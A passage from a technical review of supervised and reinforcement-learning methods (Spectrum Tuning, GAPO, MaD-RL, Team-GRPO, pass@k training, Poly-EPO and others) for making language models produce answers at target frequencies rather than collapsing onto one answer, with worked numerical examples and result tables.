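Sorensen and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. One version computed the loss only on the first output of each sequence, which makes the method almost the same as ordinary SFT. Its divergence from the target was 0.067 and it gave 37.9 valid different answers from a description, both as good as the full method. Including the later outputs in the loss helped only when the prompt contained examples. With three examples and no description, the version trained on first outputs gave 33 valid different answers, compared with 42 for the full method.

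The choice of data mattered more. Training in the same format on questions with single correct answers gave a divergence of 0.111, while an equally small selection of the Spectrum data gave 0.086. Starting from the instruction-tuned weights gave the same average divergence as starting from the base weights, 0.069. The narrowness that post-training produces is therefore reversible, at least in models of this size.

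The price is that the result is not much of an assistant. These are the scores for Gemma-3-12B on tests of following precise instructions (IFEval), of difficult science questions (GPQA) and of chat quality (AlpacaEval 2):

| Gemma-3-12B | Spectrum-tuned | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 41% | 44% | 81% |
| GPQA | 26% | 25% | 38% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6% | 7% | 54% |

Spectrum Tuning did little harm to the base model, but it provided almost none of what ordinary post-training adds. It includes no safety training, and the models try to follow any description, including harmful ones. Sorensen and colleagues think good chat and good coverage may fundamentally conflict, in which case developers might need a separate model for each. Training took 16 to 30 hours on four A100 processors.

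### When there is only one answer per prompt

Unlike surveys, which supply many answers to the same question, most fine-tuning datasets have one answer per prompt. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives that answer every time, so training makes the model less likely to give other answers that were plausible under the base model. An entropy bonus counteracts this, but it also raises the probability of nonsense. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) shows this with samples from a model trained with such a bonus. Its method, GEM, applies both the data-matching objective and the entropy bonus to the model's own distribution, which raises the probability of unlikely tokens less. Two methods from 2026 are more selective. SED-SFT, as Skobelev and colleagues describe it, encourages entropy only in some places, and TOFU, from *Diversity in Large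 Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), adapts a loss that computer-vision researchers use when some categories are rare.

During training, *TS2* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) turns scores into probabilities with *sparsemax* instead of the usual function. Sparsemax gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero, and its loss reaches zero as soon as the correct token leads by one point. If the correct token scores 2 and the others score 1 and 0, for example, the loss is already zero. Ordinary sampling from the same scores gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the second token can still appear. An added penalty removes probability from implausible tokens. When only the correct token is left in the plausible set, this penalty becomes ordinary cross-entropy with a smaller or larger weight, and that weight determines how much variety remains. Xu and colleagues report better accuracy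 and diversity than earlier methods on chat and code. None of these four losses specifies how often the alternatives should appear, so they can preserve the base model's information about frequencies but not correct it. Plain SFT has the better target when many answers per question are available.

### Comparing whole outputs

The remaining difficulty is that texts such as translations and programs have too many possible versions to list. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, compare the average properties of the model's outputs with those of real ones. A frozen copy of the model reads each text, and its internal activations become a list of numbers, $\phi$, that describes the text. The loss is the squared distance between the average $\phi$ of the model's outputs and the average $\phi$ of human ones. To lower it, they sample $n$ continuations of a prompt and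 give continuation $j$ the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)\;-\;\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_{j'}),$$

where $y$ is the real continuation and the $\hat y$ are the model's. The first term rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalizes similarity to the other samples.

A simple case shows why this leads to the right frequencies. Suppose there are only a few possible answers and $\phi$ records which one was given, so that the product is 1 for two identical answers and 0 otherwise. The average reward for answer $a$ is then $2p(a)-2q(a)$, which is zero for every answer only when the model's frequencies match the target. If the target is 70/30 and the model is at 90/10, the common answer gets an average reward of −0.4 and the rare one gets +0.4.

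With real texts, how well the guarantee holds depends on how much $\phi$ records about each text. If $\phi$ recorded only the number on a die, a model that rolled only 3s and 4s, equally often, would match a fair die's average of 3.5 without matching its frequencies. Jelassi and colleagues rely on the activations containing enough information to rule out such coincidences, and they add ordinary cross-entropy to the loss.

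The experiments covered programming and translation, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On a set of programming problems, the method matched or exceeded RLVR both in the accuracy of the model's top answer and in the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, without running any programs to check them. It also predicted unseen human text better than SFT did, while RLVR made the model worse at this than before training. Better prediction means a lower forward KL from human text to the model, which is evidence that the two distributions are closer. But this measure averages over tokens in many different contexts, and none of the tests measured how often the model gave each answer to one fixed prompt.

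## Can reinforcement learning reward a distribution instead of a single answer?

In ordinary RLVR, each answer earns its reward alone, and it makes no difference how often the model gives it. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;=\;\sum_{y\text{ correct}}\pi(y),$$

which is just the total probability of a correct answer, however the model divides it.

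With a KL penalty, the ideal result of such training keeps the reference model's odds between correct answers. But if the penalty is weak, training can increase the lead of an answer that is already common. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score. On average, a training step changes the score of answer $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. In the earlier example of an African capital, where the model names Cairo 45% of the time and Moroni 5%, this expression is 0.225 for Cairo and 0.025 for Moroni. Both answers are correct, but Cairo's score rises nine times as much because the model samples it nine times as often. Once the wrong answers are gone, every reward equals the average and the updates stop, however the probability is split between the correct answers.

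In *MaD-RL*, a study from Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of drift. They began with models that wrote solutions to math problems in each of five languages about equally often. After training that rewarded only correctness, the models wrote mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another.

An obvious remedy is to add the entropy of the answer distribution to the reward, weighted by $\lambda$. As in supervised training, this also makes wrong answers more likely, and they usually far outnumber correct ones. The best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $r(y)$ is its reward. If two correct answers have reward 1 and 10,000 wrong ones have reward 0, the wrong answers together get about 0.001% of the probability at $\lambda=0.05$, 18.5% at $\lambda=0.1$, and 97% at $\lambda=0.2$.

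Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found that an entropy bonus gave only small and inconsistent gains in *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, and that the results were sensitive to the bonus's weight. Their own method rewards the total probability of correct answers and penalizes uneven shares among them, so its target is always an even split. In the example of the African capitals, the penalty would apply to the 90/10 split between Cairo and Moroni. Because the penalty compares only correct answers, moving probability to wrong answers would not reduce it.

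### From a gap in frequencies to a reward

Kulkarni and colleagues allow any target over a fixed set of categories. Let $p^*(c)$ be the share that category $c$ should have, $\pi(c)$ the share it has now, and $D$ a divergence between the two distributions. If a training step changes the shares by small amounts $\delta(c)$, the divergence changes by $\sum_c \frac{\partial D}{\partial \pi(c)}\,\delta(c)$. If every answer in category $c$ earns a reward $R(c)$, held fixed during the step, the expected reward changes by $\sum_c R(c)\,\delta(c)$. These two changes are exact opposites when

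$$R(c)=-\frac{\partial D}{\partial \pi(c)}+\text{constant}.$$

The constant drops out because the $\delta(c)$ add up to zero. A step that raises the expected reward therefore lowers the divergence, and ordinary reinforcement learning software can do the training, as long as it updates the rewards when the shares change.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used training method, already samples a group of answers for each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's average. The exact value of $\pi(c)$ is unknown, so the method estimates it with $\hat\pi(c)$, the share of answers in that group that fall in category $c$.

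Suppose the target is an even split among five categories, and a group of eight answers is divided 5, 2, 1, 0 and 0 among them. The observed shares are 0.625, 0.25, 0.125, 0 and 0. The table gives the reward for each answer under the four divergences that Kulkarni and colleagues use, with constants that make every reward zero when the observed shares match the target.

| Divergence | Reward | Category with 5 | Category with 2 | Category with 1 |
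|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, $\tfrac12\sum(\pi-p^*)^2$ | $p^*-\hat\pi$ | −0.425 | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| Forward KL | $p^*/\hat\pi-1$ | −0.68 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Reverse KL | $\ln(p^*/\hat\pi)$ | −1.14 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p^*+\hat\pi}{2\hat\pi}$ | −0.21 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Answers in the overcrowded category lose reward, and the lone answer gains some. The two missing categories get no reward under any of the four, because they have no answers to reward.

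GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which is −0.27 under squared error. Summing the results within each category gives total pushes of −0.78, +0.44 and +0.34. Under forward KL, the totals are −1.4, +0.4 and +1.0. Squared error therefore gives the larger positive push to the category with two answers, although that category already has more than its share, while forward KL gives most of the positive push to the rarest category.

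The difference between forward KL and squared error grows as categories become rarer. With exact shares, the average push that forward KL gives a category is $p^*(c)-\pi(c)$, the same as in supervised training on the target distribution. Suppose the target is 20% for each of five categories, and the model puts 96% on one and 1% on each of the other four. Forward KL then gives each rare category a push of 0.19, while squared error gives it 0.009.

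### GAPO, or squared error with an even target

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues at Amazon had already used the squared-error reward in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2025), without deriving it from a divergence. Their method, GAPO, gives a valid answer the reward $1-(f-1/L)$, where $f$ is the answer's share of the valid answers in the group and $L$ is the number of valid options. An invalid answer gets −1. In the group of eight, the rewards would be 0.575, 0.95 and 1.075. Each is 1 higher than in the table, but GRPO removes this difference when it subtracts the average.

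Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to pick one item from random lists of 4 to 12 items. They then tested the models on ten lists of eight items from categories that were not in the training data, such as planets and musical instruments, asking for a choice 100 times per list. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from an even split was below 0.1 for the trained models and above 0.3 for the original Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

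This is a large improvement, but a score just below 0.1 is still possible with sizable errors. A model that never picked two of the eight items and chose evenly among the other six would score 0.096, using natural logarithms. A perfect sampler would score about 0.01 with 100 draws.

The effect carried over to requests without a list. Across ten categories such as cities and celebrities, the 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers in 500 tries after training, up from 24. It also wrote more varied poems, dialogues and song choruses, although it had trained only on picking items. Anschel and colleagues print ten sample jokes from each model. All ten from the original model were the one about scientists not trusting atoms, compared with five from the trained model. These requests had no target frequencies, so the results show only that the answers became more varied,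 not that their frequencies were right. The trained model also occasionally wrote nonsense, such as a dialogue that opened with "Did you how was your day?"

The training did little harm to performance on standard benchmarks. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 83.5% to 77.2% when answers had to be in the required format, but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% when the grading was lenient about format. Scores for harder mathematics, programming and general knowledge changed by less than two and a half points in either direction, on subsets of about 200 problems.

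### Leaving out two of the five options

Kulkarni and colleagues compared the four rewards on a similar task, using a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for one of five things, such as the oceans. One target was an even split. The other gave nothing to the two options that come first in the alphabet and a third to each of the rest. These are the average Jensen-Shannon divergences from the target after training, with the options listed in the prompt:

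| Reward | Even split: training topics | Even split: new topics | Three of five: training topics | Three of five: new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.200 |
| Forward KL | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.147 |
| Reverse KL | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.185 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 0.191 |

Sampling noise alone would give about 0.017 for the even split and 0.008 for the other target. Forward KL did best on new topics and squared error did worst, by this and most other measures of distance. Forward KL also produced more answers not on the list, 1.9% and 3.1% for the two targets compared with 0.7% and 0.8% for squared error, probably because the penalty for invalid answers is fixed and so counts for less when the other rewards are larger.

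For the last column, a model that ignored the exclusion and chose evenly among all five options would score 0.164. On new topics, three of the four rewards produced worse scores than that, and forward KL was only slightly better. The models learned which oceans to leave out but hardly learned the alphabetical rule. Unlike an even spread of answers, an unusual set of proportions did not carry over to new topics.

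When the prompt did not list the options, the divergence on new topics rose to between 0.14 and 0.43, and 10% to 24% of the answers were invalid.

### Five languages for the same problem

In the more realistic experiments, the category was the language of the solution, and the model also had to solve the problem correctly. For two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, the languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French. For CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, they were Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript. The prompt never named a language. The second target now excluded English and Chinese for the math problems, and Python and C++ for the programming problems.

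The original model wrote nearly everything in English or Python, so its groups would have contained no other language to reward. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages. They then trained on a weighted sum, $\alpha$ times correctness plus $1-\alpha$ times the distribution reward, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.9. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct. The ranges cover the medians for all four rewards and both targets:

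| Benchmark | Pass@1, correctness only | Pass@1, with distribution reward | Divergence from three-of-five target: reverse KL | Divergence from three-of-five target: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.006 | 0.095 |

On the even split, median divergences were below 0.005 for GSM8K and below 0.008 for MATH. Every run with a distribution reward came closer to an even split than the best correctness-only run, but pass@1 was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. Compared with the fine-tuned models that the training started from, accuracy changed by between -0.2 and +10.4 points.

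Some of the lost accuracy follows directly from the target. The fine-tuned model solved 47% of the problems it answered in C++ and 15% of those it answered in Go, and the second target ruled out C++. These figures are only a rough guide to skill in each language because the model chose which problems to answer in which language.

The distribution pays for accuracy too. If $a(c)$ is the accuracy in language $c$, training with the reverse KL reward amounts to maximizing $\alpha\sum\pi(c)a(c)$ minus $1-\alpha$ times the reverse KL from the target. The best mixture is

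$$\pi(c)\;\propto\;p^*(c)\,e^{\alpha\, a(c)/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is the optimum of ordinary RLHF with the target in place of the reference model. With an even target and the accuracies above, the model should write C++ about 1.5 times as often as Go at $\alpha=0.55$ and 17 times as often at $\alpha=0.9$. The experiments also had a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model, which the formula leaves out, but they moved in the same direction. On CodeContests with an even target, the divergence under the reverse KL reward was 0.0025 at $\alpha=0.55$ and 0.040 at $\alpha=0.9$.

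The experiments provide limited evidence about frequencies for two reasons. First, the reported shares are totals over 200 problems with four answers each. A model that always answered one fifth of the problems in Hindi, another fifth in French, and so on would get a perfect score, even though it never varied its language on any single problem. The training reward discourages this because it counts languages within a single prompt, but the published scores can't rule it out. Second, both targets give every allowed language an equal share, rather than unequal shares such as 50/30/20, so a model could match them by learning which languages to use and spreading its answers evenly.

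### Why the best reward changed

Forward KL had worked best on the simple choices, but reverse KL came closest to the target in five of the six combinations of benchmark and target, including all three that excluded two languages. Kulkarni and colleagues say their experiments do not isolate the cause of this difference, and the two settings differ in group size, length of training, starting model and correctness reward.

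One plausible explanation for the poor result of squared error on CodeContests is that it penalizes excluded languages too lightly. Suppose that one answer in a group of 16 is in Python when Python should have no share at all. Squared error gives this answer −0.06, and the penalty shrinks further as Python becomes rarer. Jensen-Shannon gives it −0.35 and forward KL −1, whatever Python's share is. Reverse KL would give minus infinity, so Kulkarni and colleagues replace the zeros in the target with a small positive number. If that number were 0.001, the reward would be −4.1. The excluded languages were also the ones the model knew best, and a correct solution in Python can earn up to 0.9 for correctness, so a penalty of 0.06 with a weight of 0.1 has almost no effect. The task with the oceans had no such competing reward.

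Kulkarni and colleagues also tried giving the distribution reward only to correct solutions, by multiplying it by the correctness score. Neither way of combining the two was consistently better.

### Languages that disappeared

In some runs, a language in the target distribution fell below 2% of the answers. At 2%, a group of 16 contains no answer in that language 72% of the time, so training cannot reinforce it. If all 16 answers are in the same language, they all get the same distribution reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero. The model can then stay where it is indefinitely, however far its distribution is from the target. The initial fine-tuning made every language available at the start, but some runs still lost one later. Supervised training does not have this weakness, because the target provides examples of the missing answers.

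### What small groups get wrong

Rare categories cause a problem even when they do appear. Mohri, Schneider and Wu derive rewards for answer frequencies from a game in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), as Kulkarni and colleagues explain. For squared error, such a game follows from the identity

$$\tfrac12\sum_c(\pi(c)-p^*(c))^2=\max_u\Big[\sum_c u(c)\,(\pi(c)-p^*(c))-\tfrac12\sum_c u(c)^2\Big].$$

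One player sets a penalty $u(c)$ for each category, and the model, as the other player, chooses its answers to keep the total penalty low. The best penalty is $\pi(c)-p^*(c)$, the squared-error reward with its sign reversed. In a follow-up, Mohri, Schneider and Zhong extend the framework to a broader family of divergences and study how to estimate the rewards from finite groups.

The estimates matter because a fixed number of samples can give an unbiased estimate of a probability or its square, but not of its logarithm or its reciprocal. Forward KL needs the reciprocal. Given that an answer belongs to a category with true share $\pi$, the average of $p^*/\hat\pi$ over groups of size $G$ is

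$$\frac{p^*}{\pi}\,\big(1-(1-\pi)^G\big).$$

The factor in parentheses is the chance that a group contains the category at all. For a category with a share of 1% and a target of 20%, the exact forward KL reward is 19. With 16 answers per group, the average reward is about 2. Groups of this size therefore lose most of the strong correction for rare categories, which is the main reason to use forward KL.

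Squared error has a simpler bias, because an answer counts toward its own category's share. Counting only the other answers in the group easily removes this bias, but GRPO adds another when it subtracts the group's average. Anschel and colleagues argue that the usual training update remains valid for group rewards because the reward formula doesn't contain the model's parameters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not enough, because an answer also affects the rewards of the others in its group, and therefore the average that GRPO compares it with.

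The effect is clearest with two answers per group. Suppose the target is 70% yes and 30% no, and each answer earns $2p^*$, where $p^*$ is its target frequency, minus 1 if the other answer is the same. The expected reward is a constant minus the squared distance from the target, so it is highest only when the model's frequencies match the target. Two yeses earn 0.4 each, two noes earn −0.4 each, and in a mixed pair the yes earns 1.4 and the no earns 0.6. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero for both answers in a matching pair, and +0.4 for yes and −0.4 for no in a mixed pair. Only mixed pairs change the model, and they always push it toward yes, so it ends up saying yes all the time.

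Gao and colleagues correct this with Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with the change it causes in the whole group's reward. In the example, the two rewards add up to 0.8 for two yeses, −0.8 for two noes and 2 for a mixed pair. If the other answer is yes with probability $p$, saying yes gives an average total of $2-1.2p$ and saying no gives $2.8p-0.8$. These are equal at $p=0.7$, as they should be.

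The same analysis can be applied to the squared-error reward of Kulkarni and colleagues, which punishes a match twice as heavily relative to the target. The table shows where each reward would lead under GRPO when the target is 70/30, ignoring KL penalties and GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards:

| Answers per group | Squared-error reward, $p^*-\hat\pi$ | Reward from the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
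| 4 | 90/10 | 100/0 |
| 8 | 77/23 | 97/3 |
| 16 | 73/27 | 93/7 |
| 32 | 71/29 | 91/9 |
| unlimited | 70/30 | 90/10 |

With the squared-error reward, groups of 16 or 32 leave only a small error. If the target is uniform, as in GAPO, there is no error in any group larger than two, because symmetry keeps an even split in balance. The targets in the MaD-RL experiments were uniform over the allowed categories, so those experiments couldn't have revealed this bias either. Larger groups don't fix the reward in the example, because its error comes from how GRPO assigns credit.

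Gao and colleagues tested their analysis with targets that really are uneven. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries, and trained Qwen3.5-9B with the reward from the example. The model had to answer with one letter as a randomly chosen adult of a given country. On 510 questions that it had not trained on, the untrained model had an average squared error of 0.197. These are the errors after training:

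| Method | 2 answers per group | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two answers per group, GRPO more than doubled the error. On 97% of the test items, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Across 13 combinations of method and group size, the formulas also predicted the probability of the trained models' most likely answer, with a correlation of 0.995.

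The better results still don't closely match the surveys. Team-GRPO reduced the total variation distance from 0.33 before training to between 0.23 and 0.24. Part of the remaining gap is noise, since Gao and colleagues drew only 32 answers per item. Despite the gap, this is the strongest evidence so far that a frequency reward can teach unequal proportions and that the skill extends to new questions.

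### Setting the rewards in advance

The bias from small groups arises because each answer's reward depends on the other answers in the group. Older work avoids this by first working out the corrected distribution. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021) describes the desired distribution of texts with a set of constraints and trains a model to match it. Korbak and colleagues (2022) explained how this differs from maximizing a reward and used it to limit the loss of other abilities during fine-tuning.

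Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models*, state the problem in a general form. Let $h(y)$ be any numerical property of an output, such as 1 if a story is about a man and 0 otherwise, and let $h^*$ be the average it should have. Among all distributions with that average, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. It has the form

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\alpha\,h(y)},$$

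where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the average come out right. Suppose a model makes 95% of the nurses in its stories women, and the target is 50%. Then $e^\alpha$ is 19, and the corrected distribution has every story about a man 10 times as often as before and every story about a woman 0.53 times as often. The stories within each group keep their relative frequencies, so this approach changes the model no more than the target requires.

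CGM-reward, one of Smith and colleagues' two training methods, estimates $\alpha$ from samples of the original model, then uses $\alpha h(y)$ as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Every story about a man gets the same bonus, regardless of what else is in the group, so subtracting the group's average is harmless. But estimating $\alpha$ requires examples of everything the target includes. If none of the initial samples were about a man, no finite bonus would be large enough.

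The other method, CGM-relax, doesn't need a precomputed bonus. It minimizes the squared gap between the current average and $h^*$, plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The average of a small group of samples varies by chance, which inflates the measured gap, so Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess. A larger $\lambda$ leaves the model further short of the target. For example, if the original share is 50% and the target is 80%, the optimum is about 75% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 79% at $\lambda=0.01$.

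In simulations with a small diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, CGM-relax could handle up to 1,000 constraints at once, while the estimate of $\alpha$ failed beyond 30. Smith and colleagues also applied the methods to protein design, image generation and language modeling, with models of up to a billion parameters, and report that they removed most of the calibration error in every application. They also report that the 2021 method did not achieve this and had been demonstrated with fewer than ten constraints.

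### Sampling in proportion to the reward

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, have yet another target. They train a model to give each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{R(y)}{\sum_{y'}R(y')}.$$

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to produce answers in proportion to their rewards. Two jokes with rewards of 9 and 6 would appear in a ratio of 60 to 40, whereas a model that only maximized its reward would always produce the better one. Anschel and colleagues cite GDPO, which uses GFlowNets to learn from human preferences with more diversity. FlowRL applies a related idea to reasoning models.

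This prevents collapse onto the single best answer, but whether the frequencies are right depends entirely on the rewards. If a reward model scored the same two jokes 19 and 16, the ratio would be 54 to 46. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't affect ordinary reinforcement learning, but it changes the frequencies here. Reward models are usually trained only to rank answers, so the zero point of their scale is arbitrary.

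Correctness rewards of 1 and 0 avoid the problem of scale because they imply an even split, but the split is among strings rather than answers. If Cairo and Moroni are both correct, and a model can word Cairo three ways but Moroni only one, equal rewards for all four strings would lead it to answer Cairo 75% of the time. To reach a target distribution, someone would have to know the right frequencies beforehand, set each answer's total reward to its intended share, and divide that reward among the answer's wordings.

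## Does rewarding a whole set of answers produce the right frequencies?

Often nobody knows the right frequencies or can list the possible answers, but developers can still score a set of independent answers by how useful they are together. The best-known such score is pass@k, which counts a set of $k$ answers as a success if at least one is correct. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues first proposed using pass@k as a goal for reinforcement learning.

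Suppose a question has two candidate answers. The first is right with probability $p$, otherwise the second is right, and the model can't tell which. (A survey works the same way if the reply of a randomly chosen person counts as right, in which case $p$ is the share of people who give the first answer.) If the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, a set of $k$ answers fails only when all of them are the wrong one, so

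$$\text{pass@}k = p\,\big[1-(1-q)^k\big]+(1-p)\,\big[1-q^k\big].$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $q$ is zero, which means that $p(1-q)^{k-1}=(1-p)\,q^{k-1}$, or

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and $k=2$, the exponent is 1 and the best $q$ is exactly 0.6, so training on pass@2 would give this model the right frequencies without anyone stating them. With $k=3$, the best $q$ is about 0.55, and it approaches one half as $k$ grows. With $k=1$, there is no balance point, and the model does best by always giving the first answer.

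Unfortunately, this works only for two answers. With more, the best distribution makes $p_i(1-q_i)^{k-1}$ equal for all the answers that the model uses, where $p_i$ is the chance that answer $i$ is right and $q_i$ is how often the model gives it. An answer whose $p_i$ is too low to reach this common value gets no probability at all. These are the best distributions for three targets, in rounded percentages:

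| Attempts, $k$ | Target 60/40 | Target 50/30/20 | Target 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100/0 | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 |
| 2 | 60/40 | 61/35/3 | 67/33/0 |
| 3 | 55/45 | 48/33/18 | 59/41/0 |
| 4 | 53/47 | 44/33/23 | 51/38/11 |
| 10 | 51/49 | 37/33/30 | 39/35/26 |

In the last column, an opinion held by 10% of people disappears at $k=2$ and is far too common at $k=10$. No value of $k$ gives the right frequencies in either column with three answers.

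The failure occurs because pass@2 penalizes a repeated answer only when it is right. The score equals the number of right answers in a pair, minus one if both are right. The survey reward that Gao and colleagues used with Team-GRPO is nearly the same, but it penalizes every repeat, so its maximum stays at the target frequencies however many answers there are.

When several answers are right, pass@k doesn't encourage variety among them any more than ordinary RLVR does, because it equals $1-(1-s)^k$, which depends only on the total probability $s$ of a right answer. It does encourage a model to spread its guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

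### Training on pass@k

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to estimate the training update without bias. For each prompt, they draw $n \ge k$ answers. Each right answer gets a reward of $k/n$. Each wrong answer gets $k/n$ times the chance that $k-1$ of the other answers, picked at random, include a right one. If two of eight answers are right and $k=4$, each right answer gets 0.50 and each wrong answer gets 0.36.

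Wrong answers share the credit for right answers in the same set, which *RSPO* (2025) calls "hitchhiking", but they can do so without training making them more likely. In the example, the average reward is 0.39, and subtracting it leaves the right answers with +0.11 and the wrong ones with −0.04. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) prove that under pass@k, a wrong answer's reward after this subtraction is never positive on average.

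Pass@k gives little weight to prompts that the model already answers fairly well, because its slope with respect to $s$ is $k(1-s)^{k-1}$. At $s=0.5$, the chance that ten attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand, and *RSPO* calls further reinforcement redundant. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives a version of the update in which a prompt has no effect when fewer than $k-1$ of its sampled answers are wrong.

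*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on pass@k can lower pass@1. Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and a training step changes these rates to 85% and 11%. Average pass@1 falls by two percentage points, but average pass@4 rises by 1.4 points because the model still almost never fails all four attempts at the easy prompt. Training on pass@4 would therefore favor this step, even though a user who asks only once would be worse off.

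Walder and Karkhanis generalize pass@k to answers with graded scores, such as stories, by using *max@k*, the score of the best answer in the set. To make this training more stable, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* proposes an estimate of each answer's contribution that averages to zero.

### Rewarding success and variety together

Pass@k doesn't directly measure how much the answers differ. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds such a measure, using an objective that is high only for sets that are both successful and varied. Every answer in a set receives the set's score, which is the defining feature of *set reinforcement learning*. The original algorithm required too much computation for large language models, so Orney and colleagues developed Poly-EPO, a version that requires less.

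For each math problem, Poly-EPO draws eight answers. A language model acting as a judge groups them by the strategy they use to solve the problem, ignoring style and the final answer. The algorithm then forms all 70 possible sets of four and gives each set the score

$$\text{share of right answers}\;\times\;\frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{4}.$$

An answer's credit is the average score of the 35 sets that contain it, minus the average score of all 70.

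Suppose seven of the eight answers are right and use the same strategy, while the eighth is wrong but uses a new strategy. Sets without the eighth answer score $1\times\tfrac14=0.25$, and sets with it score $\tfrac34\times\tfrac24=0.375$. The wrong answer gets a credit of +0.06, compared with −0.875 under plain GRPO, and each right answer gets about −0.01. If the eighth answer were right as well as new, its credit would be +0.125. Orney and colleagues intend the wrong answer to get positive credit here, because a promising strategy often fails at first and training should not abandon it immediately.

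The incentive can favor wrong answers on problems that only one strategy can solve. Suppose a model uses that strategy with probability $1-e$ and otherwise gives a wrong answer, each time with a different strategy. The average score of a set of four is then $(1-e)(1+3e)/4$, which is highest at $e=\tfrac13$, so the ideal model under this objective would be wrong a third of the time. This is an extreme case, since real mistakes often share a strategy, and when many strategies succeed, a model can get enough variety from right answers alone.

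When every answer is right, the objective reduces to the expected number of different strategies in a set. An even split maximizes this, so the method can match a uniform target, but not a target such as 70/30.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 math problems. On new problems, they report gains of up to 20% in pass@$k$, and Poly-EPO's advantage grew with $k$. By contrast, at $k$ of about 32 and above, the untrained model did better than both the GRPO version and a version with a novelty bonus added to the reward. The text includes no specific claim about pass@1.

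The majority votes provide some indirect evidence about how often single answers are right. When Orney and colleagues drew many answers and took the most common one, Poly-EPO was at least as accurate as the alternatives, but its winning answer had a smaller share of the votes. On questions where the majority is right, a smaller share means a single answer is right less often.

During training, the number of different strategies among Poly-EPO's correct answers rose steadily, while the number among GRPO's began to fall after about 200 steps. However, the same judge counted these strategies and made the groupings that determined the reward, so some of the increase could reflect the judge's mistakes.

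A test with equations avoids this problem. The model had to find a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as $y=x^2+3x+7$, and answers counted as different if their numbers differed. GRPO soon converged on a single kind of solution, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. This is good evidence of coverage, but it doesn't show whether the frequencies are right, because the equation has infinitely many solutions and no obvious target distribution.

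### Crediting each answer for what it adds

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, give each answer credit for the variety that the group would lose without it. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, provides a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers. If $m_i$ is the average similarity of answer $i$ to the others, the variety of a group of $G$ answers is

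$$D=-\frac1G\sum_i\ln(1+m_i).$$

The credit $s_i$ is $D$ for the whole group minus $D$ for the group without answer $i$. SetPO multiplies $s_i$ by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the score that GRPO has already computed from correctness.

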